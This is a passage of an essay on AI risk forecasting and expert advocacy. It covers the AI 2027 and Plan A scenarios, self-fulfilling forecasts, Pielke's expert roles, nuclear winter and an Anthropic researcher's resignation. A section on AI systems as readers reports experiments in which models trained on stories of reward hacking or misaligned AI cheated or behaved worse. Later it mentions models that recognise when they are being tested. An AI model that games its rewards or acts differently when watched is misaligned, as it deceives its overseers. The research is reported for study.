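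Kokotajlo worries most about AI companies. He told Sun they might use *AI 2027* in investor pitches to raise money and go faster, and to justify cutting corners on the grounds that China or a less careful rival would otherwise win. He said this kept him up at night a bit. He defended publishing the scenario by arguing that the companies would find excuses to do what they wanted anyway, so it made little difference to them, and that the public needs to know. He compared the situation to being on a bus that seemed to be heading off a cliff. He said he would feel silly telling everyone not to talk about it in case the driver accelerated, when the best hope was to get the driver to brake.

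He claims the scenario has little influence on some audiences and a lot on others. He says it is an open secret that many people at the companies already expect something like *AI 2027*, so they have less to learn from it than the public does. Investors are a harder case, because some of them may not have believed superintelligence was near, and a vivid forecast by a critic of the industry could persuade them better than a company's own advertising.

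*SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI over safety shows he disagreed with the company in at least one serious way, but doesn't rule out that he still shares its other assumptions. This is a good point about where the forecast came from, although it doesn't show whether the shared assumptions are wrong.

### From forecast to plan

The group had promised recommendations in the appendices to *AI 2027*, so its later shift from forecasting to recommending policy was not a retreat under criticism. In October 2025, in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, Turner and Kokotajlo called the first scenario a descriptive forecast and announced that the next would be "prescriptive", showing roughly how the American government should act. They wanted to test policies by presenting them as a story, a method they called "scenario scrutiny". They argued that many proposals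 fail when someone tries to write a plausible sequence of events in which the proposal makes the world better.

The AI Futures Project spent most of its time for a year on the scenario. Its announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction" and "the least bad plan we currently know of". The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors, led by Thomas Larsen and including Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, who also worked on the first scenario.

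Kokotajlo described the scenario's plot in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. By 2028 AI has become perhaps the biggest issue in the presidential election. The candidates debate options ranging from Plan D, the default of racing ahead, to a deal with China, and the scenario doesn't specify who wins. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree not to let AIs automate AI research and improve themselves as fast as they can. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The delay is meant to allow time to deal with five problems, in order of priority: loss of control, concentration of power, a third world war, jobs, and terrorists with biological weapons. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* points out that even with the delay, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by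 the mid-2030s.

Only one part of Plan A is "not a prediction". As Kokotajlo told Lawfare, the authors just assume that the government does what they recommend. The parts before and after that assumption are forecasts. The first is that superintelligence would come in 2030 without a deal, although 2030 is rather late for Kokotajlo and closer to Larsen's view. The second is what would follow if the deal were made. Plan A can therefore fail in two ways. The plan could be unwise, or it could be wise but the authors could have wrongly predicted its consequences.

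Scenario scrutiny can't test a step that the authors have assumed, and several critics questioned steps of this kind. One reader, commenting below the announcement, called the document amazing but thought it took for granted that by 2028 political leaders would see AI the way the AI safety community does. He also asked why the government in the story never simply takes over the AI companies, given how unpopular they are. Another reader, in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, observed that any concrete scenario includes unstated assumptions about who may decide, who may overrule them and who complies without being forced to. Kokotajlo regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China. He now thinks that serious domestic regulation would be easier to get and would make the deal more likely.

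Others doubted that Plan A would persuade anyone. A commenter on the forum thread said they had always struggled to understand who such documents were for, since politicians don't know or care about some of the ideas in it. Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, called it a wish list and a positive vision. The headline on Axios' *First look* (2026) called it a "new warning", which suggests that writers known for predicting disaster can still be read as issuing warnings when they label their work differently.

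Even so, the label did some good, because it let critics of Plan A argue about whether the plan would work. Critics of *AI 2027* had spent much of their effort working out what its authors wanted. Kokotajlo also told Lawfare about an encouraging development after publication: about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that the government should be able to slow AI development and coordinate this with other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. He didn't claim that Plan A was the cause.

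### Forecasts that change what they predict

Huang and Jessica's deeper objection to forecasting AI was that forecasters are part of the world they predict. In their examples, people who bet on the next pope had no effect on the cardinals, but forecasts that Hillary Clinton would win in 2016 may have kept some of her supporters at home, although Jessica admitted that this was an explanation after the fact. Venture capitalists who predict that a company will dominate its market can invest so much in it that it does.

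In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster could publish an accurate election forecast if voters respond to it by backing the likely winner or the underdog. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked the same question that year about social predictions in general, including forecasts of prices. All three concluded that at least one public forecast will prove accurate if the forecaster knows how people will react and small changes in the forecast produce only small changes in the reaction.

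A numerical example shows how. Let *f* be the published probability that countries race to build superintelligence, and suppose that the true probability after publication is 0.30 − 0.20*f*. One could get this formula from Kokotajlo's bus. Say that companies respond to a forecast by accelerating, which adds 0.10*f*, while an alarmed public makes them brake, which subtracts 0.30*f*. The forecast is then partly self-defeating. An accurate forecast has to equal the probability that it produces:

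*f* = 0.30 − 0.20*f*, so 1.20*f* = 0.30 and *f* = 0.25.

Suppose instead that the companies respond strongly and the public hardly responds, so that the probability is 0.10 + 0.50*f*. This forecast is partly self-fulfilling. Setting *f* = 0.10 + 0.50*f* gives 0.50*f* = 0.10, so the accurate forecast is 20%.

| Published forecast | Result if partly self-defeating | Result if partly self-fulfilling |
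|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 10% |
| 20% | 26% | **20%** |
| 25% | **25%** | 22.5% |
| 30% | 24% | 25% |
| 60% | 18% | 40% |

In each case only one public forecast is accurate. A forecaster who ignored her own influence in the first case might publish 30%, and the true figure would drop to 24%. If she corrected her forecast to 24%, the true figure would rise to 25.2%, and a few more corrections would bring her very close to 25%. If *AI 2027* frightens governments into slowing AI down, it could turn out wrong in the same way as the forecast of deaths on the weak bridge. Kokotajlo told Sun that he expected 2027 to be "a mess" regardless, with critics picking out whatever the team had missed.

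The general result can be seen on a graph with the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis. The curve can't start below 0% or finish above 100%, so if it has no jumps, it must cross or touch the diagonal line where the two are equal. Real responses do sometimes jump. For example, a government might ban a technology whenever the published risk is 20% or more. If the risk is 10% with the ban and 30% without it, publishing 30% triggers the ban and lowers the risk to 10%, while publishing 10% averts the ban and leaves the risk at 30%. No single figure is accurate, but the forecaster can truthfully publish both if each is given with its condition.

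### When several forecasts would come true

Simon's result guarantees at least one accurate forecast, but there may be several. Arms races are an example, because each country may race only if it expects the other to. Suppose that the probability of a race is 5% after any forecast of 15% or less, and 65% after any forecast of 45% or more. For forecasts in between, the probability is twice the forecast minus 25 percentage points. Three forecasts are then accurate: 5%, 25% and 65%. The middle one is unstable. If the forecaster says 26% instead of 25%, the probability rises to 27%, and if she keeps updating her forecast to match the new probability, it climbs to 65%.

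A forecaster in this position who cares only about accuracy has no reason to publish 5% rather than 65%. Either forecast would be honest, and publishing it would make it accurate. Better evidence won't help her choose, because she already knows everything about how people will respond.

If she chose the forecast with the best expected score, she could make an arms race more likely. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared error, on which lower is better. An accurate forecast of *p* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 for 5% and 0.2275 for 65%. The 5% forecast scores better only because an outcome close to certain is easier to predict. If the highest accurate forecast were 95%, it would tie with 5%. If it were 98%, its expected score would be 0.0196, and a forecaster who wanted the best score would choose it and make an arms race nearly certain.

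To choose sensibly, she has to think that a race would be bad. Earlier sections gave reasons against using values as evidence, but she would be using hers only to choose among several true forecasts. Still, publishing 5% would then have much the same purpose as a recommendation. Hedging doesn't remove the choice as long as she publishes one figure. She could publish all three, explain how each would come about, and leave the choice to governments and voters, though this would also affect what they expect of each other.

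The footnote in *AI 2027* disclaims this use of a forecast. Plan A comes closer to endorsing it. It presents its plan as plausible enough to aim for, and a treaty of that kind depends on each government expecting the other to keep it, so the plan may become more plausible as readers come to find it plausible.

Nobody has measured how companies, voters and governments respond to such forecasts, so it is uncertain how far any of this applies to AI in practice. Huang and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about how large the response is. If it were very small, with a true formula of 0.30 − 0.01*f*, the accurate forecast would be 29.7%, and an author could ignore the problem.

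### AI systems as readers

Scenarios also reach AI models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text. Some people worry that a model trained on many stories about treacherous AIs will behave like one. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project discusses a 2025 experiment by Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers wrote two sets of fake articles and blog posts about Anthropic's model Claude. In one set, Claude often "reward-hacks", meaning it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is marked, and in the other it never does. They trained one version of Claude on each set and gave both versions a hard task on which cheating was tempting. The version trained on the reward-hacking set cheated more.

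The group was not alarmed, because the researchers had trained Claude on the documents in concentrated form, which affects a model more than the same text scattered through its original training data. Further training aimed at the model's behaviour then removed most of the effect. The group also thought that one more scenario was "a drop in the ocean" and that companies could filter such stories out if they turned out to matter. In a footnote, they acknowledged that an AI might recognise itself in *AI 2027* if the scenario proved eerily accurate. Kokotajlo told Sun more bluntly that builders who find raccoons living in their moon rocket should take them out, but that nobody should fly in that rocket afterwards.

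*Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 study by Cameron Tice and colleagues, weakens part of this reply. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, from scratch on text with different amounts of discussion of AI behaviour. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training reduced both effects but did not eliminate them. So text about AI can affect a model's behaviour even when it is mixed into the general training data rather than concentrated at the end of training.

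But the researchers added a great many documents, and one scenario is a tiny fraction of a model's training data. The good examples also had the larger effect in the study, which supports another of the group's arguments. The group wrote that if stories can make AIs worse, they can also make them better, so developers should supply plenty of good ones rather than ask people to stop describing what might go wrong.

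## Reasons to advocate and reasons to hold back

The AI Futures Project moved from forecasting to recommending, and told its readers when it did. Most researchers never choose a role so openly. A climatologist who takes a reporter's call, or an engineer who leaves an AI company and explains why on social media, may be reporting facts, warning and campaigning at once. Their colleagues will argue afterwards about which of these were appropriate.

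### Pielke's four roles

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke describes four roles that experts can play. They are ideal types, so a real person may fit none of them exactly. The last column of the table applies them to the invented estimate of a 5% chance of a severe engineered pandemic this century.

| Role | What the expert does | With the 5% estimate |
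|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Does research and stays out of politics | Publishes it in a journal and takes no calls |
| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions from decision-makers | Tells a minister how far licensing laboratories would lower it |
| Issue advocate | Tries to narrow the choice, often to one option | Campaigns for licences |
| Honest broker | Clarifies or widens the choice | Sets out licences, vaccine stockpiles and doing nothing, with the likely results of each |

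Pielke doubts that pure scientists exist, because funders expect research to be relevant. He compares the honest broker to a travel website, which shows customers where they could go and leaves the decision to them. According to a review in American Scientist, the scheme also rests on two views of democracy. In the view Pielke names after James Madison, politics is a contest between interest groups, and scientists, like anyone else, may lend their knowledge to one of them. In the view he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts explain the options to the people who have to choose.

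Pielke considers open advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he objects to the "stealth issue advocate", who pushes a policy while claiming only to report the science. Weber's lecturer who lets the facts speak for themselves is an early example. Pielke also thinks that people who call themselves "science communicators" without asking what they are trying to achieve tend to become stealth advocates.

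The right role for an expert depends on the situation, and Pielke contrasts an approaching tornado with a national abortion policy. When a tornado is coming, everyone in town wants to live and the basement is clearly the best place to go, so a forecaster who urges people to go there is hardly taking sides. No forecast can settle abortion policy, because people disagree about values. As with the tornado, almost nobody wants a global catastrophe, but people disagree sharply about what to give up to prevent one.

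Pielke thinks one person can rarely be a good arbiter or honest broker on heated subjects, since everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant. He would leave both jobs to committees. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), is more sceptical. It draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who held that all analysis serves some constituency and wanted experts to be "thoughtful partisans", who admit whose interests they serve but still try to help solve the common problem. Lindblom has a point, because even a travel website has to decide whether to list trains. But a broker who has left out an option can add it when somebody complains, while an advocate has a reason not to.

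### Schneider's double ethical bind

The United States had a hot, dry summer in 1988, and reporters wanted to know whether the greenhouse effect was to blame. The climatologist Stephen Schneider had warned about carbon dioxide for years, and in *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988* (Schneider, 1988) he wrote that he was pleased people were finally listening. He also feared that after one cold, wet summer the public would lose interest and scientists would lose credibility. He said scientists were in a "double ethical bind" because the scientific method requires them to state their doubts, but to prevent harm they also have to reach the public, and a twenty-second television spot that reaches 50 million people is too short to include those doubts.

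The climate scientist Stephen Schneider's best-known account of the conflict between honesty and effectiveness comes from a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. As scientists, he said, he and his colleagues had to include every caveat. As human beings, they wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which required public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements", he said, and make little mention of doubts. He said that no formula could solve this and that each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", adding, "I hope that means being both."

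Critics who quoted Schneider usually left out the last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further and misquoted him in the newsletter of the American Physical Society as saying that scientists should consider stretching the truth. Simon notified the editor of the error after the issue had gone to print. Schneider replied in the same newsletter that he had been deploring what sound bites do to science, and that he had campaigned for years against the idea that ends justify means. The full quotation supports him on the main point, but it is a little less innocent than he claimed, because striking a balance between honesty and effectiveness normally means accepting less of each.

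His own solution was for scientists to look for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to publish at every length, from editorials to books, so that anyone who hears the short version can find the caveats. He thought they should say whether any probability they give is objective or subjective, and what it is based on. Above all, they should tell audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while "what to do" is a choice about values. In 1988 he had already said that scientists who promote their own view of the world must first admit openly what it is.

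Schneider's favourite metaphor was a die with 120 faces, each a kind of weather, on which greenhouse gases replace some of the cold faces with warm ones. If the number of heat wave faces rises from 10 to 20, the chance of a heat wave doubles from 1 in 12 to 1 in 6, but a single heat wave is only two-to-one evidence that the die is loaded. A scientist can explain this in twenty seconds without hiding anything, so a good metaphor is sometimes enough to resolve the bind.

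Scientists can also feel pressure in the other direction, to play down the worst cases. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, describes a "reverse double ethical bind", in which scientists do this because they believe people act only when they have hope. In both cases, scientists let the effect they want to have decide what they say about the facts.

### The case for speaking out

One can set out the argument for a duty to speak in six steps:

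1. You have good reason to think that a disaster is likely.
2. The people who could prevent it don't know this.
3. They probably won't find out unless somebody tells them.
4. If you tell them, they are more likely to act well.
5. Anyone who can help to prevent a great harm at modest cost ought to do so.
6. So you ought to tell them, and plainly enough for them to understand.

Few people would deny the fifth step, which the climate scientist Michael Mann expressed with a public-safety slogan in RealClimate's *If you see something say something* (2014). The other steps are factual claims that may be true of some dangers but not others. The conclusion supports only a warning, and recommending a law requires the further premise that the law would work.

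Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that most people who fear AI fail at the sixth step. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) describes a dinner at which he urged the guests to tell an elected official what they really thought. The boldest remark anyone made was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, and that he thought superintelligence might start to wipe out humanity within as little as three years.

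Soares uses "courage" to describe what people say, not their tone. Someone who believes that AI is a senator's most likely cause of death can tell him so politely. But Soares thinks someone who mainly fears superintelligence shouldn't talk only about terrorists with bioweapons just because that sounds more respectable. He says people accuse him of avoiding a trade-off between honesty and effectiveness, and he replies that the two mostly coincide in this case. He sees policy experts saying less than they believe, unlike the scientists Schneider saw, who were tempted to say more than they knew.

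Soares acknowledges that his evidence for the fourth step is thin. It concerns SB 1047, a California bill that by his account more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say much more openly that AI could cause extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, since people who thought everyone was going to die would hardly ask for annual reports. He admits that each of them could fit the bill's failure to what they already believed, so it doesn't support either conclusion over the other.

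Soares puts more weight on the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The two approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would yet do so in public. The endorsements show that blunt language didn't put off some serious readers, but not that it changes votes.

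One commenter said it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't find it so, because the listener then wonders whether the speaker thinks he is an idiot. Soares agreed that speakers should take account of what their audience believes, and said he had never wanted anyone to feign certainty. Another commenter thought disaster was much less likely, but pointed out that people can state a milder view just as plainly. This seems right, and it shows how little the advice covers, since courage helps people say what they think whether or not it is correct.

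### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, concentrated on the third step. In *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), he argues that policy ideas don't spread by themselves. A cheap technique for making AI more reliable may spread without help, because companies want reliable products, but they have a strong incentive to fight a law that restricts them. Legislators' staff are also extremely busy. He calculates that a congressional aide who works 3,000 hours a year on six policy areas, each with 20 topics and 25 proposals per topic, has one hour a year for each proposal.

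He then counted the people working on AI governance in the United States, using organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He sorted them by job title into researchers and advocates, and divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their colleagues did. He left out government employees, technical researchers, and professors who had no tie to a policy institute. He found 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1.

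Researchers also do some lobbying. Green-Lowe estimated that if each spends a tenth of her time on it and is half as effective as a professional, the ratio of researchers to advocates is still nearly 3 to 1. His count left out the ten employees of his own organisation, which had failed to win funding from most of the big donors. Including them lowers the original ratio to 3.1 to 1. He admitted to making snap judgements about whom to include, and he offered to show the list of names only to people with a good reason to see it. The exact figure therefore deserves little weight, but no plausible correction would make advocates outnumber researchers.

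The count doesn't show whether three researchers for every advocate is too many. Green-Lowe compares researchers to surveyors on a building site and advocates to carpenters. One surveyor can greatly help a thousand carpenters, but five surveyors and one carpenter will never build many houses. The comparison works if everybody knows roughly what to build, and Green-Lowe believes they do because he thinks almost any policy would be much better than the present lack of one. But if some laws would do harm, or would use up the only chance to pass a good one, a researcher who prevents such a mistake may be worth several advocates. Green-Lowe also had an interest in the answer, since his series opened with an appeal for donations, though that doesn't affect the count.

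*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of another advocacy group, repeats the 3.6 figure and reports that, of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 518 mentioned "cyber", 15 mentioned "superintelligence" and one mentioned "takeover". The essay also describes a joint submission that named no specific risk, although most of the roughly ten organisations behind it had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI. The drafters feared that officials would stop reading if they met a danger they didn't believe in. This was a defensible judgement about one audience, but officials who read only such documents can't learn what worries the people who wrote them.

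One fear is that advocacy could backfire, for example by turning AI safety into a partisan cause. The essay responds that AI policy is already partisan and the rules are already flawed. This is its weakest passage, because both problems could still get worse.

### The case for restraint

A person can know how bad a disaster would be without knowing how to prevent it. An atmospheric chemist can calculate how much smoke a burning city gives off without knowing how Soviet generals would respond to an offer to disarm. Someone who trains AI models knows how they behave in tests, but treaties and liability law are outside their field. This is a strong reason for experts to be modest about remedies, but not to keep quiet about the danger, since the people who understand treaties can't start work on a problem they haven't been told about.

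Advocacy can also distort the advocate's own research, even if she is scrupulously honest. For example, a scientist's calculations might contain 100 errors, half of which make a danger look larger than it is and half smaller. Because she has publicly demanded action, results that weaken her case strike her as odd, so she rechecks them carefully and finds 80% of the errors behind them. Results that strengthen her case look about right to her, and there she finds only 40%. She has now corrected 40 errors that made the danger look too small and 20 that made it look too large, which leaves 10 of the first kind and 30 of the second. Her estimate is now biased toward overstating the danger, even though every correction was justified. A scientist who had campaigned against regulation would be biased in the other direction.

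Scientists who never speak in public have opinions too, so keeping quiet would not remove the risk of bias. When authors advocate openly, readers at least know which way they may lean. It would be better for colleagues with different politics to check the work.

The last argument for restraint is that a society needs some facts that all sides accept. A scientist who campaigns gets the whole benefit for her cause, but everyone in her field shares the loss of trust, so there may be more campaigning than even the campaigners would like. Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* acknowledges the risk that politically prominent scientists will undermine their own authority, but asks whether those who believe society is in danger are morally obliged to promote policies anyway. Experiments can test whether experts lose credibility when they recommend a policy. The argument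 applies most strongly to official advisory bodies, which would be hard to replace as a common source of facts. Pielke complains that some of them have let themselves become advocates, notably over COVID-19.

In 1988 Schneider told scientists who preferred to stay out of public debate altogether that they were leaving others to explain their science. If those people did it badly, he said, the scientists would be partly to blame.

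### Nuclear winter

Scientists have tried all of this on a global danger, with mixed results. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks were studying how a nuclear war would affect the ozone layer when they realised that smoke from burning cities and forests could block much of the sunlight. Five American scientists, the best known of whom was the astronomer Carl Sagan, then calculated how far temperatures would fall. The group became known by its initials, TTAPS.

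*Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983) presented the results to readers of *Foreign Affairs*, a journal for people who make or study foreign policy. It said that after a 5,000-megaton war, the northern continents would freeze for months in near darkness, and almost all farming in the Northern Hemisphere would fail. Even 100 megatons, 0.8% of the world's strategic arsenal by explosive power, could be enough to cause a climatic catastrophe if every bomb fell on a city. The danger seemed to have a rough threshold of a few hundred explosions over cities.

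Sagan was fairly open about the uncertainties. His group's model moved smoke up and down but not sideways. He wrote that winds might reduce the cooling by about 30%, and that he had left this correction out to provide "a small margin of safety". He also left out an effect that could have made the cold last longer. These were judgements about which errors are worse, the kind Rudner and Douglas described, and readers could see them and disagree.

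He then called it an "apparently inescapable conclusion" that governments must cut their arsenals as fast as possible to below the level that could cause such a catastrophe. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) gives his target as fewer than 1,000 weapons worldwide. The United States and the Soviet Union had nearly 50,000, so he was asking for a cut of about 98%.

Many people accepted nuclear winter without accepting Sagan's policy conclusion. Brian Martin, who analysed the dispute in 1988 as a case of politics in science, reports that the US Department of Defense took nuclear winter seriously and treated it as one more reason to prevent war by staying strong. The Australian government used it to defend its alliance with the United States, arguing that Australia would gain nothing by closing the American bases on its soil, since nobody would escape the cold. Martin attributes the disagreement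 to different assumptions about political leaders, neither of which the climate models supported. Sagan assumed that leaders could not be trusted with weapons that might end civilisation, while the defenders of existing policy assumed that leaders would go on being responsible.

A rough calculation shows how much the climate science added to the case for cutting arsenals. Sagan cited an estimate that blast, fire and radiation in a large war would kill up to 1.1 billion people. If a war with fewer than 1,000 weapons would kill 200 million, then without counting climate effects, cutting arsenals to that size would save lives on average unless it made war more than 5.5 times as likely. If cold and famine after a large war would kill another 2 billion, the threshold rises to 15.5 times. People who think that big arsenals hardly affect the chance of war should favour the cuts with or without nuclear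 winter, and people who think that disarming would make war 20 times as likely should oppose them either way. The climate results matter only to people whose estimates fall between the two thresholds, and anyone's estimate depends on how well they think deterrence works, not on climate science.

The estimates soon became milder. Schneider, the climatologist who described the double ethical bind, had done early work on nuclear winter with his colleague Starley Thompson. Thompson and Schneider (1986) revised the theory in *Nuclear winter reappraised*. Martin reports that they thought "nuclear autumn" would be a better name for the likely effects, though they denied that this meant rejecting the basic idea. Other researchers doubted that there was a sharp threshold, which removed much of the basis for Sagan's target. The episode is modest evidence that scientists who care about a danger can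 still publish results that make it look smaller.

According to Johns Hopkins APL (2024), an American research laboratory, research largely stopped after the Cold War and revived in the 2000s because the arsenals of India and Pakistan were growing. The newer models predict serious climate effects even from a regional war, yet governments have shown little interest. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on a hostile blog, contrasts the single-digit cooling that the climatologist Alan Robock has predicted with the original figure of about −25 °C for the continents. That comparison is fair only if both figures describe the same size of war and the same places, and Sagan had always expected the oceans to cool by no more than a few degrees. Single-digit cooling could still be a disaster. Sagan noted that a drop of just 1 °C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada.

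### The dispute over Sagan's conduct

Sagan announced the nuclear winter theory in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, on 30 October 1983. The question on the cover was whether nuclear war would be the end of the world. More than 10 million Americans received the supplement, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. A conference in Washington opened the next day, and the scientific papers appeared about two months later. Nearly 100 scientists had already gone over the findings at a closed meeting in April, so the early publicity was less of a problem than it looks.

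George Rathjens of MIT called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" that he could remember. Sagan had thanked him in *Foreign Affairs* for discussing or reviewing a draft. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in 1986 that the subject had become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity.

Martin's criticisms are more specific. Many readers thought the 100-megaton case meant 100 bombs on 100 cities, when it meant 1,000 bombs, each on an urban target that would burn well. A companion paper by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and others raised the possibility of human extinction in its summary and conclusion but never discussed it in the body. Martin questioned how everyone could die in Tasmania, an island far to the south with hydroelectric power, many sheep and few people. He thought the two sides were mostly answering different questions. The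 TTAPS group wanted to show that the worst could happen, and their critics wanted to know what was most likely. Both questions are legitimate, but readers of *Parade* could easily mistake a claim that the worst could happen for a claim that it was the most likely outcome.

The organisers of the Washington conference had ruled that speakers would discuss science, not policy. When the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader asked whether a successful first strike would amount to suicide, Sagan said this was a policy matter that he didn't want to discuss at length. Nader persisted, and Sagan answered that if "Nation A" carried out such a strike on "Nation B", it would very probably have committed suicide even if Nation B never fired back. Martin compares this to scientists who lead people a long way down one of several roads and then stop, saying that going further would be policy.

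By Pielke's standard, Sagan was an open advocate in *Foreign Affairs*, where he announced his policy conclusions in the subtitle. He came closer to stealth advocacy at the conference. If he had told Nader plainly what he thought governments should do, and which part of that was science, his critics would have had less to complain about.

Both sides also attacked each other's motives and credentials, which were not evidence of how cold it would get after a nuclear war. Russell Seitz, an associate of a Harvard research centre, wrote that the peace movement had inspired the theory and that the TTAPS group had chosen assumptions to get the result it wanted. The group replied that its work had won prizes, and one member called Seitz a stock investment consultant who was dabbling in physics, a description Martin found inaccurate.

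### Whether warnings serve the warner

A similar argument broke out in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes his post on X, in which he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that many executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity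 within ten years at more than 10%.

Several writers thought the warnings were good for business. According to the subheading of Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, insiders who talk of extinction mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, made a more careful case in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He accepts that the risks may be real. But OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and investors will pay most for the most powerful technology in history. He thinks Coxon's warning helps the share sales, whether or not Coxon means it to.

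Others replied that no sane company would advertise like this. Months earlier, Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, had imagined a door-to-door salesman whose microwave ovens cook dinner perfectly but have a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race. If the warnings were marketing, they were a massive failure. The technology newsletter Big Technology pointed out that politicians had responded to the Anthropic researchers by calling for hearings and pauses, just when the companies needed to grow quickly to justify their valuations.

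The critics' answer, in GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't*, is that a slower pace might suit companies that were struggling to finance and build data centres. Days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI supported him. President Trump rejected the idea because he feared losing the lead to China. GZERO's point is reasonable, but it makes the theory much harder to test. If warnings count as self-interested both when they attract investors and when they lead to restrictions, almost nothing an insider said could count as sincere.

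Coxon's own finances don't settle much either. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees' shares vest only after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. This is decent evidence that he wasn't trying to raise Anthropic's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*. But he accused OpenAI of recklessness too, and suggested that an industry-wide ban on some kinds of progress might be necessary, which seems unlikely to raise the value of its shares. Big Technology adds that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcasts, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but says, correctly, that this doesn't invalidate their warnings.

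A speaker's motive for giving a warning can cancel its value as evidence of danger, but can't make it evidence of safety. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is on course for a catastrophe. She believes that insiders would speak out 60% of the time if this were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so when one does, she should raise her estimate to 40%. If she then becomes convinced that the warning was a sales pitch, and that insiders would have given it 60% of the time in either case, she should return to 10% but go no lower, because the warning is equally likely whether or not AI is on course for a catastrophe.

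A better way to judge Coxon is by what he was in a position to know. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, does this in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), although he thinks extinction by 2030 is an absurd fantasy. He objects to the people who spread lies about Coxon's career or called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Coxon had spent about three years inside the two companies, so he could testify to what many people there believe, though his testimony doesn't settle whether they are right. Philip Ball complains in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that journalists hardly asked whether they were, because they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best.

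Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* notes that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. When an interviewer pressed Coxon for details, he mentioned a new virus and attacks on critical infrastructure. A virologist or a power grid engineer would be a better witness on those threats. He also said that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, which other researchers can check whatever they think of his reasons for leaving.

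## What fear, hope and vivid detail do to readers

Arguments about warnings often depend on guesses about how readers will react. Nate Soares thinks blunt talk of extinction gets through to people, while Saffron Huang worried that a grim scenario would make newcomers to AI think the outcome was inevitable. Psychologists have tested guesses like these for about seventy years, mostly with messages about smoking, disease and safe driving. They have run far fewer experiments on dangers that threaten everyone at once.

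### Threat, then efficacy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, an influential theory of why some fear appeals work and others fail. Her *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) explains the model step by step, with skin cancer as one of the examples.

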